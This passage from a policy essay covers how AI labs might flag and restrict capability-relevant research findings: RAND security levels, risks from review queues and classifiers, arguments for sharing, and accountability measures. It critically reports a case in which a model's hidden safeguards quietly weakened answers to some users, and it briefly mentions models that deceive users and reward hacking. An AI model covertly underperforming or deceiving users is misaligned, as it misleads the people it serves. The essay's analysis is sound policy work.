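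RAND illustrates the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who works on training data and wants to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, a cleared researcher writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and sends it through a monitored channel.

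At level 4, two people must approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who may not see technical content, and the answer arrives on a storage device handed over under a two-person rule.

Levels 4 and 5 would change much of a researcher's day. At level 4, staff leave their phones outside secure areas, go through checks on the way out, and work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They need permission for foreign travel, must report certain personal relationships, and can't use cloud-based AI coding assistants on sensitive work. Systems running the most sensitive work have no internet connection, so research agents there would need a local copy of the literature. Level 5 bans remote work on insights and may require staff to live on site. The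 experts mostly agreed that these measures were burdensome and that strong attackers made them necessary, but disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden.

### The queue and the classifier as targets

Restricted review creates a new theft risk because the review queue collects valuable tricks in one place, with notes on why they matter. A thief would normally have to search thousands of logs to find a few. In the example, the queue would gather more than 9,000 relevant findings in a year.

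The queue also conflicts with RAND's monitoring rules. At level 3, repeated copying from several compartments to one place should set off an alert, and a flagging system would do this continually. If the laboratory exempted the queue from the alert, an intruder who took over the queue's account would also be exempt.

It would be safer to leave each finding where it is and put only a reference number in the queue. Software could assemble the bundle when a reviewer opens the case and remove access after the decision. RAND recommends a similar approach for software that combines sensitive components. The laboratory could also divide reviewers by subject, so one stolen account would expose only part of the collection.

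A related weakness is that a classifier that screens every project needs access to all of them, while compartmentalization gives each person or system only the information it needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools, including research automation systems, may show people information from compartments they aren't authorized to access. This could happen if a classifier explained a flag on one project by comparing the output with a secret result from another.

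Training the classifier on past flagged findings adds to the danger because the model may memorise them. Even at level 2, RAND calls for a specific risk review before anyone trains a model on sensitive insights, and for keeping the resulting model inside the same security boundary.

Running a separate copy of the classifier in each compartment, with no shared memory, would limit the damage from a break-in, but no copy could then catch a technique split between two projects. A partial solution is for each copy to report unexplained gains, such as "training took half the expected time", without describing the method. At level 5, even a central review group would be impossible for the most sensitive work, since staff in those compartments may not have access to other compartments.

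### The case for sharing

Handling findings this way risks theft, but withholding them also has drawbacks. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argues that telling people what AI systems can and can't do lowers overall risk, even if it also speeds up AI development. Developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and governments respond largely to what AI can do. People outside the field learn the most from this information, while those advancing AI fastest already have a good idea of what it can do. He guesses that the benefits are roughly 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration.

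He also thinks acceleration does less harm than it seems to, at least for agents built on language models. If people find the easy improvements now, fewer will be left when investment rises, so later progress will be slower. He guesses that speeding up AI by one day this way slows it by half a day later. He also guesses that a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, so the half day gained makes up for the day lost. His range for the later slowdown is 0 to 0.9 days, so the net effect could be anything from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days, measured in days of preparation now.

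Christiano made this argument about evaluation tasks, test results and small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from those results. Failing to flag such findings might do more good than harm. He says the point about easy improvements applies less to making models more efficient, so it gives less support for releasing the training trick in the example. The point is also weaker for agents now, because it depends on low investment and companies have since invested heavily in them.

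When a finding is flagged, a laboratory can often share what the model can do without widely sharing how to make it do it. If a new prompt raises a model's score on a cyberattack test, safety teams and policymakers need the new score, but only a few people need the prompt. This isn't always possible, because outsiders may need the prompt to check the score.

*On closed-door AI safety research* raises a different objection, that companies already withhold useful safety work. A former OpenAI employee wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished, although a current researcher said it published most of its work on extreme risks. The post calls withholding safety work for commercial advantage "safety hoarding". A company might want to be known as the only safe developer, or to meet future regulations before its rivals do. It might also hide a technique because using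 it would be expensive and ignoring it would look bad.

When a company withholds a safety technique, other companies release models that the technique would have made safer, and outside researchers repeat work that someone has already done. The post acknowledges that its claims about motives are speculative and says that ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a good paper, probably explain most unpublished work. It also accepts that companies should hold back some research that would advance capabilities.

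Restricted review is compatible with sharing if most holds are short. It could also help researchers publish, because a written decision that a result is not capability-relevant would make it harder for managers to block publication on those grounds. Companies may be able to share more sensitive results through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed through the Forum to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances. The public description doesn't mention sharing fixes, and it is unclear how binding the agreement is.

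### When a flag becomes an excuse

Companies often have both commercial and safety reasons for keeping the same information secret. When OpenAI withheld the architecture and training method of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, Albergotti (2024) reported that Anthropic was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back capability findings for competitive reasons. Under such a policy, whoever classifies a result as safety or capability also decides whether it stays secret.

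The rubric protects some findings from misuse of the label. A study showing that a company's model deceives users would embarrass the company but would not help anyone build a better model, so the second question rules out a flag. Without this protection, a company might use the label to withhold such a study. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models.

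The rubric offers much less protection to safety methods that make a model more useful. A reliable way to stop reward hacking would probably also make the model better at programming, and could meet the criteria for a flag on all four questions. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives the same example of work that companies have a commercial reason to keep private. Flagging it would be correct under the rubric, but would also give the company a respectable reason to withhold something every developer needs.

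In June 2026, Anthropic faced a public dispute over a similar kind of sorting. Its new model, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that detected requests for help developing frontier language models and made the answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's explanation, which cites both AI accelerating its own development and a ban on using Claude to build competing models.

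After protests from researchers, Anthropic made the safeguards visible. Fortune (2026) reported in a follow-up that the company would openly send flagged requests to an older model and give software developers a reason. Willison (2026) quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff" and argues that it should drop this kind of refusal altogether. The safeguards sorted users' requests, not research findings, so the case doesn't show how accurate a flagging classifier would be. But it suggests that researchers will object strongly to a restriction they can't see, especially one that also protects the company from competition.

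One critic, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, suggested reversing the restriction, so that the company with the best model could not use that model for frontier development but everyone else could. His suggestion points to a useful test for any hold. If a company withholds a finding because it might speed up AI, its own capability teams shouldn't have it either. The hold is at least partly commercial if those teams use the finding while outside safety researchers can't see it.

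An auditor could also compare results that received similar capability scores. If the company held 60% of those that made its products look bad but only 30% of those that made them look good, capability relevance would not explain the difference.

### Reasons, expiry dates, appeals and counts

Written reasons make such checks possible. For each hold, the reviewers should name the reusable part, state whom it would help, explain why a narrower restriction wouldn't be enough, and record any commercial interest the company has in the finding. The full statement has to stay secret, but the team can receive a short version, such as "held for training efficiency, decision due on 1 March".

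Every hold should also have an expiry date, after which the finding goes to the team unless someone renews the hold with a new reason. A first estimate for that date is when ordinary progress would match the gain. For the gain of 1.5 in the example, this takes about five months at Tadepalli's pooled rate, or anywhere from about two and a half months to a year across the plausible range of rates. By then, others will probably have reached the same efficiency in other ways, although the trick might still help them if it works alongside those improvements.

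Appeals are difficult because a team can't argue for a finding it hasn't seen. A cleared safety researcher who took no part in the first decision could read the finding and argue for its release. Wasil and colleagues propose a similar appeal for cases where the benefit to safety outweighs the risk. They also worry that board members might fear retaliation for advising against publishing something their leaders wanted published. Reviewers who release something valuable could face the same pressure, so their pay and promotion shouldn't depend on managers who benefit from secrecy.

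Finally, the company can publish how many findings it flagged, released, edited, shared and still holds, without describing any of them. In the example, the classifier flags about 8,700 outputs in a 13-week quarter, and about 2,300 of those are relevant. If the company still held 6,000 of the flagged outputs at the end of the quarter, the rubric would not support more than half of those holds. A company could hide this by calling more of its findings relevant, so the counts need an outside check. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests independent auditors who sign confidentiality agreements and get full access to a company's safety research. They could apply the rubric to a random sample of held findings without seeing the company's decisions.
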